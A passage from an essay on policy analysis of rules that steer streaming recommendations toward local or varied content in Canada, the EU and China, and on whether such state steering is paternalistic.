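| 1 per cent | 20 per cent | 56 per cent |

Under a viewing target, the more often people refuse Canadian titles, the more of them the service has to show. By contrast, a fixed diversity term is eventually outweighed if a listener keeps skipping what it promotes. A service could also meet the target by finding the Canadian titles each viewer is most likely to enjoy. That would be much better for viewers, but it gets harder as the target rises.

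One commissioner, Bram Abramson, dissented because the CRTC had put off developing common data standards. Abramson pointed out that services can identify a song from a hummed melody but often have no data on whether it is Canadian. If each service designs its own measures, nobody will be able to compare their results. Abramson wanted to start collecting and publishing information at once, with industry reports over the next three years. Viewers need this data too, since a service that can't identify Canadian works can't label them or let anyone filter them out.

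The rules then became part of a trade dispute. In August 2026, after talks between Canada and the United States collapsed, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that American demands would have weakened Canada's ability to protect its culture. *Culture Off the Table* (Geist, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Canadian negotiators had refused to include changes to the discoverability rules. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 26 August that the regulator would continue but was still settling the dates of its proceedings. No detailed commitments were in place at that point, so there was no effect on viewing to measure.

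Quebec also has its own law, Bill 109, on French-language works on streaming services. *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online* (Geist, 2026) argues that the law is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. Geist expects Ottawa to support a legal challenge if the law takes effect. Such a challenge would test who may order the steering, but not how much of it viewers should accept.

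### Europe: a share of the catalogue

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, requires member states to make on-demand video services devote at least 30 per cent of their catalogues to European works and "ensure prominence of those works". Services with a small turnover or audience are exempt. Its stated purposes are to promote cultural diversity and support European production, so the rule is meant mainly to benefit European culture and the people who make it.

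The directive leaves services considerable freedom in how they give European works prominence. Its introductory text suggests a section for European works linked from the home page, a way to search for them, or a minimum share of European works among those the service advertises, for example in banners. Viewers can easily ignore a section or a search tool, and those who want European films would probably welcome both.

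The catalogue quota can affect choice more than a change to the home page. To meet a 30% quota, a service with 1,000 titles, 200 of them European, could add 143 European titles, and viewers would lose nothing. It could instead drop 334 non-European titles. Viewers could then no longer find those titles even by searching, whereas a re-ranked song is still available to anyone who searches for it.

The quota also doesn't guarantee that viewers see anything unfamiliar. Someone who watches only Scandinavian crime dramas could have a home page full of European works with no variety. Rules about where works come from do more for diversity across a culture than for diversity in one person's viewing. This is also true of Canada's rules, which a service could partly satisfy by promoting world-famous Canadian singers.

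The 30 per cent figure also shows little about effects, because it counts titles in a catalogue whether or not anyone watches them. The Netflix research described earlier found that recommending a title makes a large difference to whether people watch it. The directive requires the European Commission to evaluate its impact by 19 December 2026 and, if appropriate, to propose changes. A useful evaluation would compare viewing before and after services changed the prominence of European works, since many services might have bought more European programmes anyway to attract European subscribers.

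### China: variety within limits

Sunstein used the term "information cocoon" in 2006 for a world in which people hear only what they choose and what comforts them. Chinese officials have since adopted the term. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and three other agencies began a three-month campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms. They told platforms to create safeguards against information cocoons, recommend more varied content, and stop pushing very similar items that get users hooked. Platforms also had to give users proper ways to say "not interested" and couldn't force them to choose interest tags.

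The campaign was due to end in February 2025, but the rules it built on have applied since March 2022 and have no expiry date. Those rules require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Platforms must also uphold "mainstream values" and prominently display content that reflects them, for example on home pages and in lists of trending topics.

Part of the regulation is openly paternalistic, since the regulator thinks people watch too much of the same thing and wants to protect them from the habit. Many users might agree, as Thaler's guests did when he took away the cashew nuts, and a working "not interested" button helps them whatever the regulator's reasons for requiring it. Promoting mainstream values also serves a political purpose, and users can't avoid that promotion by turning off personalisation.

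Gentle steering is easier to defend when users can still get everything else, but they can't when a state that demands variety also removes material it dislikes. A feed could cover opera, football, farming and astronomy, and score very well on every measure of diversity, while leaving out any criticism of the government. Users who wanted that criticism couldn't get it by skipping, searching or switching to another Chinese platform.

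There is some evidence that companies responded. In 2025, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website explaining how its recommendations work. But explanations and new buttons don't show that people now watch a wider range of videos. To test that, independent researchers would need data on what users saw and watched before and after the campaign.

### Coercing a company and steering its users

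Governments can impose obligations on companies without steering their users. Canada's levy on streaming companies, for example, doesn't alter any viewer's home page. It required the companies to put 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content, until the regulator, the CRTC, decided to triple the rate. In June 2026, the government told the CRTC to review that decision. Legree (2026), in *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*, describes the government working on new instructions to the regulator that October. Van Dyk (2026), in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*, reports that the culture minister, Marc Miller, insisted in November that the companies would eventually pay their fair share but wouldn't give a date.

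A government could also steer listeners without coercing the company. If it paid a music service to put D in second place and the service gladly agreed, the listener would get the same list as under a compulsory rule. A useful check is to ask whether users would object if the company had adopted the policy on its own. If they would, they object to the steering. If they object only because the state ordered it, they are worried about government control of the media, which can be a good reason for concern even when the songs are excellent.

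YouTube's campaign combined the two complaints. A company has an interest in describing limits on its own freedom as limits on its users' freedom, and users may well prefer some of those limits. OpenMedia separates the complaints better, because it wouldn't object to the CRTC giving people the option of a Canadian feed. Requiring a platform to offer that option coerces the platform, but users can ignore it.

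The purpose of the steering also matters. AFP's *How the French language contributed to the US-Canada trade war* (2026) quotes Carney on "threats" to the French language and to "Quebec culture". Promoting French songs to counter such threats isn't paternalistic, though listeners may still object to being used for a cause. They have some say in this one, since Canadians can vote on the policy and the CRTC received 135 submissions before writing its framework.

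A reason for steering users can be worse than a paternalistic one without being paternalistic itself. A government that filled home pages with praise of itself to stay in power wouldn't be doing it for viewers' good. Most people would rather have a broadcaster that recommended too much opera because it thought opera was good for them.

The paternalism objection is strongest against a steerer that acts for users' own good, covers the whole market, hides what it is promoting, and responds to refusals by promoting more of it. A private company, a public broadcaster or a government can do some of this. A company that secretly tries to improve its listeners is more open to the objection than a public broadcaster that explains its policy and lets people switch the steering off. But only a government can make every large service steer in the same direction, so it has more reason to let users opt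 out. When the CRTC sets terms for each streamer, it could require the streamer to label promoted content and let users turn the promotion off. It could also set targets for what people are shown instead of what they watch.
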